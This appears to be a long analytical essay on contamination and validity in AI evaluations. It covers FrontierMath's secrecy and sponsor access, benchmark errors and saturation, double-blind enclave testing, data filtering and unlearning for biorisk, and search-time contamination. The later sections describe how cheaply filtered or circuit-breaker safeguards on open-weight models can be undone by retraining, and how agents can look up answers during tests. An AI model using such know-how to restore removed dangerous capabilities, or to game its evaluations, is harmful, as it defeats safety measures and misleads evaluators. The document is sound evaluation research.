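The best-known private benchmark is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a specialist needs several hours for a typical problem and several days for the hardest. A model being tested can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns the answer. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI made 12 of the 350 public.

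Secrecy keeps questions out of the training data, but a model may still have trained on the documents they were written from, which is the derivative contamination that Angulo and colleagues describe. Published work that a question's author never used can also give away much of the answer. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model seemed to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint, so tracking the problem's sources would not have prevented the shortcut.

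Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* defends giving models web search on the grounds that the problems aren't public and looking up papers is allowed. That makes sense for measuring how much mathematics someone could get done with the model's help. But if the model found some of the steps in a paper, solving the problem is weaker evidence that it could have worked out those steps itself.

### Who had seen FrontierMath

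When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not say that OpenAI had paid for it. Its contract barred it from disclosing this without OpenAI's permission, which it got only ahead of the launch of o3, a model for which OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score. Once it had permission, Epoch named OpenAI as its sponsor but still did not explain what OpenAI could see of the benchmark.

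Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch was still finalising those 50, so they could not have served as a check on the o3 score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known the details of the sponsorship, although the contract would have let Epoch tell them that an AI company was paying.

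The complaint became public in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Epoch said in the comments that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the problems in training. One reader advised Epoch to get the agreement in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse.

Epoch's statement did not suggest that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer can keep a promise not to train on a test's questions and still benefit from the test. It could run several versions of a model and release the one that scores best, or see which branches of mathematics come up and generate practice problems in those branches.

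Epoch held some material back, so it is still possible to check whether access gave OpenAI's models an advantage. OpenAI later had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 but only 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4 it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, and had not seen the other 20. If access helped, OpenAI's models should do better on the problems whose solutions the company had. The figures below come from Epoch's post on GPT-5.4 and its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

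| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, scores were higher on the 20 problems Epoch withheld from OpenAI, the opposite of what a leak would produce. The most likely explanation is that those problems happen to be easier, which could hide a small benefit from access. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch correctly reports that this difference is not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that access didn't help. With only 53 problems in the smaller group, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the result is consistent with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point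 advantage. And because OpenAI had the text of all the Tiers 1–3 problems, the comparison cannot detect a benefit that came from the questions alone.

This is about the best check possible from the published scores. It was possible only because Epoch did not share everything with OpenAI.

### Mistakes in a secret test

In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 12. People had been citing the benchmark's scores since its release about a year and a half earlier.

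The errors may also have distorted what people thought the models could do. While GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled more than a hundred runs by different models. Across those runs, the models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%) at least once, and Epoch expected that figure to level off below 70%. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were right. If so, even a flawless mathematician would not have scored much above 70%, and the errors probably explain part of the models' apparent limit.

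Outsiders can catch such mistakes when a benchmark is public. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, tried its agents on the chemistry and biology questions, noticed errors and had experts look into them. The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes FutureHouse's finding that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the official answers to 29% of the text-only questions in those subjects. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

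With a private benchmark, readers depend on the owner to look hard enough for errors and to announce what it finds. Making a benchmark public doesn't guarantee that errors will be corrected quickly, either. SWE-bench Verified was public, but nobody established how many of its tasks were faulty until OpenAI's own audit in 2026.

### Whether private benchmarks last longer

A benchmark can stop being useful without any leak, once the best models all score about the same on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this saturation. Their study, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, covers 60 text-only benchmarks and asks which kinds saturate. For each benchmark they take the best model's score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, and calculate

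R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE  and  S = exp(−R²)

Here *SE* is the standard error of the difference, roughly the gap that chance would typically produce. *S* is near 1 if the top five models' scores are closer together than that, and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues treat an *S* of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and it advises builders not to rely on a private test set alone as a long-term defence. However, the sample contained 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. Each private benchmark accounts for 25 percentage points of its group's saturation rate, so the study could easily have missed a large difference.

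Saturation is also a poor measure of whether secrecy works. Even if no question leaks, scores will converge once the models learn to do the task, and Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe this as progress. FrontierMath's Tier 4 may be an example. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on it, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported a score of 98% for the model of that name. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems between the two scores, but fixing the answer key cannot explain most of the 60-point rise.

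The count of 29 is much less reliable than the ranking of the benchmarks, because it depends on a choice in the formula. A few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, so to stop them dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root when they calculate the standard error. On a 400-question test where the best model gets 90% and the fifth-best 85%, the standard error is calculated as if there were only 20 questions. This gives a standard error of about 10 points and an *S* of 0.79, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With all 400 questions, the standard error is about 2.3 points, the gap is statistically significant and *S* is 0.01. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of the study's five saturation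 categories.

Age and test size had the most consistent links with saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, although the trend was not statistically significant. The link with size comes partly from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Writing more questions is still sound advice, since a bigger test can separate models that a small one cannot.

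Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. One of the study's examples is ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles. This advantage may not last long, as GPT-6 Astra has scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the series.

### Testing a model without showing its developer the questions

Most commercial models run on the developer's own computers, so the developer receives even a private question the first time the evaluator uses it. Contracts can forbid the developer from storing the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that nobody does so by accident. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which developers guard closely.

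On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of tests in which the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an institute for auditing AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with questions that no model had ever processed. They came from a reserve of questions for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions.

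The pilot described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip first produces a signed fingerprint of all the software it is running, and each side checks that this matches the software it agreed to. Google then sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections. Each side must review and approve the other's code before anything runs. Either side can black out code that contains trade secrets, as long as that code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

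Trask and colleagues disclose how the pilot fell short of this design. Gemini depends on some of Google's proprietary code, and replacing that code was too big a job for the project. AVERI therefore went ahead knowing that it could not inspect all the code or confine it to approved functions. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint.

The second shortcoming matters because the security argument assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker will not conspire against the user. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, from whom the evaluators were trying to hide their questions. The announcement says without qualification that Google cannot see the questions, which is more than an outsider could verify. The system still protects them much better than a promise not to keep logs, because Google would have had to subvert it deliberately, whereas an ordinary log can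 leak by accident.

Trask and colleagues report no scores, so their contribution is to show that the method works with real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial in 2024 by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and part of a public dataset. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, and most of the delay comes from legal agreements and code review. The pilot ran on a single graphics processor, and the method has yet to be extended to the largest models, which need many at once.

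Double-blind testing prevents the developer from seeing the questions, but it doesn't keep their source documents out of the training data. It could also make errors in the test harder to find, because the developer, who has an incentive to report wrong answers in the key, sees only the model's score.

### Questions from after the training cutoff

Evaluators can also use questions written too recently for the model to have trained on them. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects problems from programming contests and records the date of each one. Its builders can add new problems as contests take place. Several models did noticeably worse on problems published after their training cutoffs, and many researchers took this as a sign of memorisation.

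In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) show that the drop in scores after a model's training cutoff can appear or disappear depending on the wording of the questions. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025 and used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from some of them into 1,643 questions that each take more than five steps to solve. Eight models with different cutoffs then answered the questions. If having the papers in the training data had helped, scores should have fallen for papers published after the cutoff. Instead they rose by an average of 2.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8).

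The team also made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing terms from the papers' abstracts. This time scores mostly fell after the cutoff. They fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three models on papers from an earlier benchmark, but by only 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models on 400 of the team's own papers. The second set of drops is so small that it would be weak evidence by itself.

When o4-mini rewrote 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked, the clear drop for GPT-4 and GPT-4o disappeared. For questions about news events from Wikipedia, rewording reduced the drop but didn't always remove it. GPT-4o-mini's drop, for example, went from 7.6 points to 5.0.

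To find out why, Zhang and colleagues turned to OLMo 2, a model with public training data, and chose 40 papers known to be in that data. They ranked 10,000 training documents by their estimated influence on each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of the multi-step questions based on the same papers. The sample is small, but the large gap suggests that questions in a paper's own words trigger the model's memory of it, and that reworking them usually prevents this.

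Zhang and colleagues warn that a steady score does not prove that a model never saw the material. They are right, but the rewriting has still worked if a model had a paper in its training data and gained no advantage from it on a five-step problem. However, the scores alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which memory did help and some other change concealed the effect.

One such change is a shift in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues cannot explain why scores rose after the cutoff, but suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial results, which make easier questions. If changes in difficulty can move scores by a couple of points within 26 months, they can hide a memorisation effect of similar size or create the appearance of one. The same could happen with programming contests if organisers set harder problems because so many contestants now use AI.

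Changes in question difficulty also make it harder to compare models over time. Suppose one model scores 70% on January's questions, and its successor scores 70% on July's. The successor is better if July's questions were harder, but the scores don't show whether they were. The evaluator can run the old model on July's questions if it is still available. When Zhang and colleagues went back to LiveCodeBench, model developers had already withdrawn two of the models that had shown the original drop.

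Exam boards repeat some questions from one year to the next so that they can compare results across years. In AI testing, however, repeated questions are the most likely to leak. Replacing all of a benchmark's questions protects it well against memorisation but makes its scores less useful for measuring progress.

### Altered questions

An evaluator can get fresh questions with less work by changing old ones. In a template, blanks replace the names and numbers of a question, and a program fills them in and works out the new answer. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 GSM8K problems and generated 50 versions of each. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered the scores of models at the time much more than changing the numbers did. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are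 a bit small. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones.

Another experiment from that year led to a milder conclusion. The company Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K. Some families of models did clearly worse on it than on GSM8K, but the strongest models' scores barely dropped. Developers have long since replaced the models tested. A model that gets 98% on research-level mathematics can presumably handle new numbers in a school problem, so evaluators who want to test today's best models this way will need to alter much harder questions.

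Altering a question can easily change what it tests by accident. Changing 16 eggs to 1,647 makes the arithmetic harder, so a lower score may have nothing to do with memory. The kiwi problem tests whether the solver can ignore an irrelevant detail, which the original problem did not test. A schoolchild who has learned that every number in an exercise is there for a reason might subtract the five kiwis too. Ignoring irrelevant details is a useful skill, especially for an agent that has to read long computer logs, but a model can lack it without having memorised anything.

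Evaluators can separate these explanations by making the same changes to questions that have never been public. If scores fall by 10 points on both the old and the private questions, the change only made the questions harder. If scores fall only on the old questions, memorisation is the better explanation. Evaluators can also give both versions to people who have seen neither, to check that the altered version isn't harder. Even then, Angulo and colleagues advise treating a difference larger than chance as evidence of overfamiliar patterns, not as proof.

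Some alterations are safe because they change an arbitrary detail. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the hidden string is unrelated to the skill of breaking in, so the evaluator can replace it before every test, and a model that memorised the old string gains nothing. The model can still follow a published guide to the break-in. To prevent that, the evaluator would have to change the weakness in the system, which would create a new challenge of unknown difficulty.

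### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Forecasting questions avoid much of this trouble. If an evaluator asks a model in May who will win an election in August, the answer is not in the training data, on the web or in the test environment. The model can have full internet access, as a human forecaster would, and the evaluator doesn't need to keep the questions secret.

Questions about future events can't be scored until the results are known, so many researchers have tried asking about events that have already happened. They choose a model with a training cutoff before the event and restrict its web search to pages from before then. Paleka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information about the outcome can get through such date filters. A news site may update an old article and keep its original date. A search engine may also rank an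 obscure old page highly because its subject later became important, which is a hint even if the page itself is unchanged. The choice of questions can also give the answer away. If a question asks whether something will happen before 2040 and the evaluator already has the answer, it must have happened.

Live tournaments have none of these leaks, because bots make their forecasts before the events happen and so cannot recall the outcomes. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series of these tournaments called FutureEval, in which AI systems compete with professional forecasters.

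A forecasting score can still mislead in other ways. A bot with web access can copy betting odds or experts' published predictions. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants good forecasts, but it makes the score weak evidence of how well the bot would do on a question nobody else has considered. Many questions also depend on the same few events, so one lucky guess about a war or an interest rate can improve many forecasts.

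Epoch has applied the same idea to mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 conjectures connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were unsolved in August 2026, so there was no answer key to find. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

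This protection does not last long. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Future models may train on those proofs. Epoch's remedy is to exclude any conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. Excluding all 17 would leave 51 and lower GPT-6 Astra's score from 3% to zero, because the two it solved are among the 17. The remaining conjectures are also likely to be the hardest, so the exclusions would make the test more difficult.

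Tests of this kind only work for some abilities. A forecasting question needs a clear outcome by a known date. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI accepts problems for a related set of unsolved problems only if a computer can verify their solutions. Many of the abilities that worry people fit neither format. A forecasting tournament cannot show whether a chatbot could guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital, because only an actual attack or an experiment with real people would settle the question.

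The closest equivalent in computer security is to ask an agent to find undiscovered flaws in current software. A working attack that exploits such a flaw is excellent evidence of ability, since the agent had nothing to copy. But if the agent finds nothing, the evaluator cannot tell whether it missed a flaw or the software had none.

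## Removing a subject from the training data

Researchers can train a model on data that excludes a subject and then test it on that subject, instead of waiting for problems that nobody has solved. This removes much more than decontamination, which deletes a test's questions but leaves the textbooks that teach the material.

Some developers remove a subject from the training data for safety, because a model that has never read about dangerous pathogens should be less useful to someone who wants to misuse them. Other researchers remove a subject to find out whether a model can work something out without having read it. Most of the experiments so far come from safety research, but they also show what a test of a model trained on filtered data can and cannot measure.

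### Filtering and unlearning

Most leading developers do some basic filtering of their data for safety before training, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that no developer had given precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result, so they built and published their own filter.

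They aimed to remove biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what a bioweapons programme would need. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers on such topics, then searched about 410 million web documents for these terms. Roughly 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then check the rest and remove those that looked relevant. Even when the classifier checked all the flagged documents, building and running the filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

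O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested two versions. The strict filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more listed terms, which removed about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the material for a final training phase. The milder filter used the classifier in the final phase only, where it deleted about 5%. In a trial, the word list caught 98% of the target documents, but around half of the documents it flagged were not targets. One listed term is "bioinformatics", so a model trained on the remaining data has also missed some ordinary biology.

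A filter that judges whole documents can also miss a stray sentence about the subject in a document about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* mentions that early language models sometimes seemed to know things that were absent from their training data, and such missed sentences may be one reason.

Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects some text on the unwanted subject and some on other subjects, then trains the model a little more. In circuit breaking, the method that O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison, this extra training scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted text and preserves that activity for the other text. Unlearning takes far less computation than training a new model, but the knowledge may remain in a form the model no longer uses.

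### What the filter took away

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the same design and amount of training, so that only the data differed. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about the target subject, where random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | All WMDP-Bio questions | Questions that other models could answer from the options alone | Remaining questions | Questions asked without showing the options | MMLU (general knowledge) |
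|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filters lowered WMDP-Bio scores substantially but hardly affected general knowledge. The table has so many columns because guessing strategies work well on the original test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, 32% of the test, and the team set these aside as open to guessing strategies.

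Not all of those answers were guesswork, though, and some of the questions set aside were probably decent tests of knowledge. One of the published examples asks what a certain enzyme does in flu viruses, and only one of the options is a true statement about that enzyme. A biologist could pick it without seeing the question. The strict filter also cut the model's margin over chance on the 405 questions from 48 points to 24. Removing biology papers shouldn't have made so much difference if the unfiltered model had relied only on test-taking tricks.

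Both filtered models still got about 34% of the remaining questions right, probably by using clues in the answer options rather than by working out a little of the missing biology. When the team hid the options and checked which answer each model gave the highest probability, both scored close to chance.

Another result supports this. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology documents to the training data, expecting scores to fall further, but the documents often raised them. The team suspects that the models learned enough of the subject's vocabulary to exploit patterns in the answer options. The language model that rewrote the documents may also have left some true facts in.

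The filtered models might have done worse only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. The team checked this by training an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 more documents in that format. Both gained about 2 points, and the gap stayed at about 10.

### Putting the information back

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and train it further. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 steps. Other researchers had usually needed only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one such safeguard, but had no effect on the filtered models. This suggests that unlearning mostly hides knowledge,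 whereas filtering stops the model from acquiring it.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of reversing the filter at under $100. This applies only if a suitable set of documents is already available. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining one to be the real obstacle, because the documents and questions they used cost their creators more than $200,000 to put together.

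A user can also put the missing information in the prompt, without training the model further. To test this, the team had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a layperson without the abstract and trivial with it. In the closed-book version, a model received only the question. In the open-book version, it also received the abstract. The filtered models did well on the open-book version because they could use the information in the abstract, even though they had never learned the subject. The models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, but every defence failed when the team combined further training with the open-book test.

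A closed-book score measures what the model can supply from memory. A user with a search engine can find the facts the model lacks whenever they are on a web page, so a low score is weak evidence of what that user can do.

The open-book score is closer to a best case for such a user than to a forecast of what they would achieve, because the experimenters supplied the right abstract every time. A real user, or an agent working for one, has to find the document, judge whether to trust it, and manage when no single document contains the answer.

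O'Brien and colleagues add in a footnote that the model is likely to offer limited uplift in such cases, because a person who can search could find the same page without it. This is convincing for a fact stated in one abstract. It is less convincing if the user needs help combining twenty papers or understanding a paper they have found, and neither version of the test measures how much the model helps with those tasks.

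### Biology models that users can retrain

Some of the clearest evidence on retraining comes from models trained on genetic sequences instead of text. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA. As a precaution against misuse, its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, trained the model on some of the excluded genomes and measured how quickly it gained the missing capabilities.

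The results depended on how closely the new material was related to the test material. When the new material included close relatives of a virus species the model had not seen, less than an hour of training on one graphics processor was enough for the model to predict that species' sequences about as well as the harmless sequences in its original training data. It had much more trouble with more distant relatives. In one experiment, its predictions improved somewhat but stayed worse than on the harmless sequences. In another, longer training made no significant difference.

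Wei and colleagues also compared the model's predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. The average correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 hours of processor time, but was still weak. They report that a simple statistical model using Evo 2's internal activity, without retraining Evo 2, could predict these effects about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. They take this as a sign that Evo 2 already contained the relevant information. However, some of that information may have come from the 400 measured mutations in each experiment that the statistical model was trained on before it predicted the rest.

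A bigger weakness is that no unfiltered Evo 2 exists. Wei and colleagues had to compare the filtered model with ESM-2, a different kind of model trained on proteins, so they couldn't say how much ability the filter had removed or when the model had fully recovered it.

Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training protein models in pairs, with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing the viral proteins lowered performance on them more in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), and 99% as much on other proteins. But most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, the only one for which the team could be confident that filtering had lowered the scores.

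Retraining on the removed families restored performance. Recovery cost more in larger models, but even the largest needed only about $47 to $79 of computing, depending on exactly when it caught up. The estimate leaves out the skill needed to retrain a model. Finding data is less of an obstacle here than for language models, because Wei and colleagues assume an attacker who can train on public biological datasets.

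These experiments measure how well models predict sequences and laboratory results, which is far from showing that anyone could use the models to cause harm. They do show that testing the released version of a model covers only users who don't modify it. If the threat model includes someone who can retrain the model, the evaluator has to retrain it too.

### Models that stop at a chosen year

It is hard to decide what to remove from the training data when testing whether a model can make a discovery. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Robert Yang, 2025) proposes making a model unlearn a scientific result together with everything that would reveal it, including paraphrases, supporting lemmas and any set of facts from which it follows. The evaluator then checks whether the model can derive the result again from permitted starting points. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiments. Either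 outcome would be hard to interpret, because a model that succeeds may not have fully unlearned the result, and one that fails may have lost something it needed for a legitimate derivation.

Researchers can also use a simpler rule, which is to train a model only on text from before a certain year and ask it to make discoveries that people made later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

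In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing on text from today's web. In an early experiment, they tested pairs of models trained on old and modern text on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, giving each model a few sample programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each exercise. The models trained on old text did far worse, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to a program in the prompt. In the best example, the prompt contained a function that shifts every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie changed a plus to a minus to produce the function that shifts them back. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding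 of inverse functions, but with so many attempts, a single changed character could also be luck.

Later text gets into these models easily. Levine and colleagues describe them as free of contamination by construction, but talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of the laws he signed. They also found that it can give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. Later text may have got in because a library recorded the wrong date for a book, or because a modern editor added an introduction or footnotes to an old one. The team's filter for anachronisms missed some of this text. A similar model, GPT-1900, had the same problem. According to the description of a stricter version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version's training data include some text from after 1900. Training a modern model further on old books doesn't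 help. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a classical Chinese model, points out that such a model has no real cutoff.

Researchers look for leaks by comparing how well a model predicts descriptions of events from before and after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several historical models in this way. Text from after the cutoff was 41% harder to predict for talkie and 30% harder for the paper's own model, TypewriterLM. A large increase, which might suggest a clean cutoff, can occur in a model with leaks. Talkie has one of the largest increases in the comparison, yet its output includes information about Roosevelt and the United Nations. An average over many events can hide a few leaks, and a single leaked page about relativity would be enough to spoil a test of discovery.

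There is also much less old text, and it is in worse condition. GPT-1914, a small model described in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), was trained on 26.5 billion tokens of books published between 1880 and 1914. It imitated the style of the period better than a modern model did, but its writing was less coherent than GPT-4o's. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used more than twice as many for a model half the size. Nearly all of Talkie's text was transcribed from scanned pages, with many errors. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on text from conventional scanning software was 30% as efficient as training on the same texts transcribed by people, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

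These handicaps make it hard to interpret a failure. Talkie did worse than its modern twin on standard tests of knowledge, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects account for some of the rest. They hope more old text will let them build a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which would still be far behind today's best. If such a model failed to find general relativity, that would be very weak evidence that a current model could not have found it.

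A success would be impressive if the researchers had ruled out a leak. But it is no longer needed to show that AI can discover something new, because models trained on unfiltered data proved open Erdős conjectures in 2026. Historical models are still useful for controlled comparisons, such as measuring how the ability to anticipate later discoveries changes with model size.

### Which model to test

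Evaluators can't tell how much of the full model's performance comes from memorisation, but if they test a filtered model instead, they are testing something that a criminal with an ordinary chatbot subscription wouldn't be using. This mismatch is worst when researchers build the filtered model only for the test. It goes away if the developer releases the filtered model, at least for users who don't retrain it or switch to another model.

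Comparing the scores of a matched pair of models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the unfiltered model got 43% of the harder-to-guess questions right and the model with the milder filter got 34%. That 9-point gap is the effect of everything the filter removed. Some of the deleted documents stated the answers, but others taught the concepts a model would need to work them out, and others were ordinary biology that happened to contain two terms on the filter's list. The filtered model may therefore have scored lower because it hadn't learned the subject, even if the unfiltered model hadn't memorised the answers.

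Researchers could delete only the documents that state a particular result and leave the rest of the field in place, which would bring the difference between the two models closer to the effect of recall. However, paraphrases and partial statements could slip through, as they do in decontamination. Maiwald and colleagues partly address this trade-off with a series of filters, from one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives to one that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. A similar series of filters for language models could show how the score changes as more of the subject is removed. A sharp fall when only the papers that state the answers are missing would point to recall, while a gradual decline would suggest that the model draws on the whole field.

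Cost is a more serious obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues trained their small models under a computing contract worth $476,000. A filtered version of a leading commercial model would need roughly as much computing as the original, and only its developer has the data to make one. Evaluators also cannot rely on an estimate from a smaller pair of filtered and unfiltered models, because the effect of filtering changes with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that the effect grew with size in their protein models, and they cite the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

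An easier way to estimate the role of memory is to compare a model's scores on material from before and after its training cutoff, which also tests the model people actually have. In *InquiTree* (2026), a test of AI agents on research problems drawn from scientific papers, every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its cutoff. The paper concludes that current models cannot yet reason robustly about truly new problems. That conclusion is too strong given the Erdős proofs, and Zhang and colleagues' experiments showed that a drop after the cutoff can come from changes in difficulty or wording.

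I don't think evaluators should always use filtered models only to estimate the role of memory and full models to assess the threat, because the right choice depends on what the model remembers.

An assessment of the threat should count the full model's knowledge of the subject, because a user who asks for a fact gets it whether the model recalled it or worked it out. It should exclude memory of the test questions, which won't help with anything outside the test. To assess what a criminal could get from a chatbot, evaluators should therefore test the full model on questions it hasn't seen. A filtered model is more informative when the concern is pathogens or software flaws that nobody has yet described, because recall would also help an attacker less in those cases.

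## Tests with web access

If a test allows web access, a model can look up the answer to a question it has never seen. Evaluators still have good reasons to allow web access. Sometimes they want to measure search skill, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats looking things up as part of the ability being tested for agents on the live web. In other tests, the agent has to download software. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that this was the most common reason agents went online in its tests. On cybersecurity challenges, agents also read documentation and used FactorDB, a public database of factorised numbers, much as a human expert would.

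Evaluators sometimes differ on whether to allow web access without knowing it. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with web access, while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly recommend either setting, so CAISI learned of the difference by reading the transcripts the others had posted.

### How the answer reaches the agent

Search-time contamination is researchers' term for an agent finding the answer on the web during the test. It is one form of the acquired contamination that Angulo and colleagues describe, so neither cleaning the training data nor using questions from after the training cutoff prevents it.

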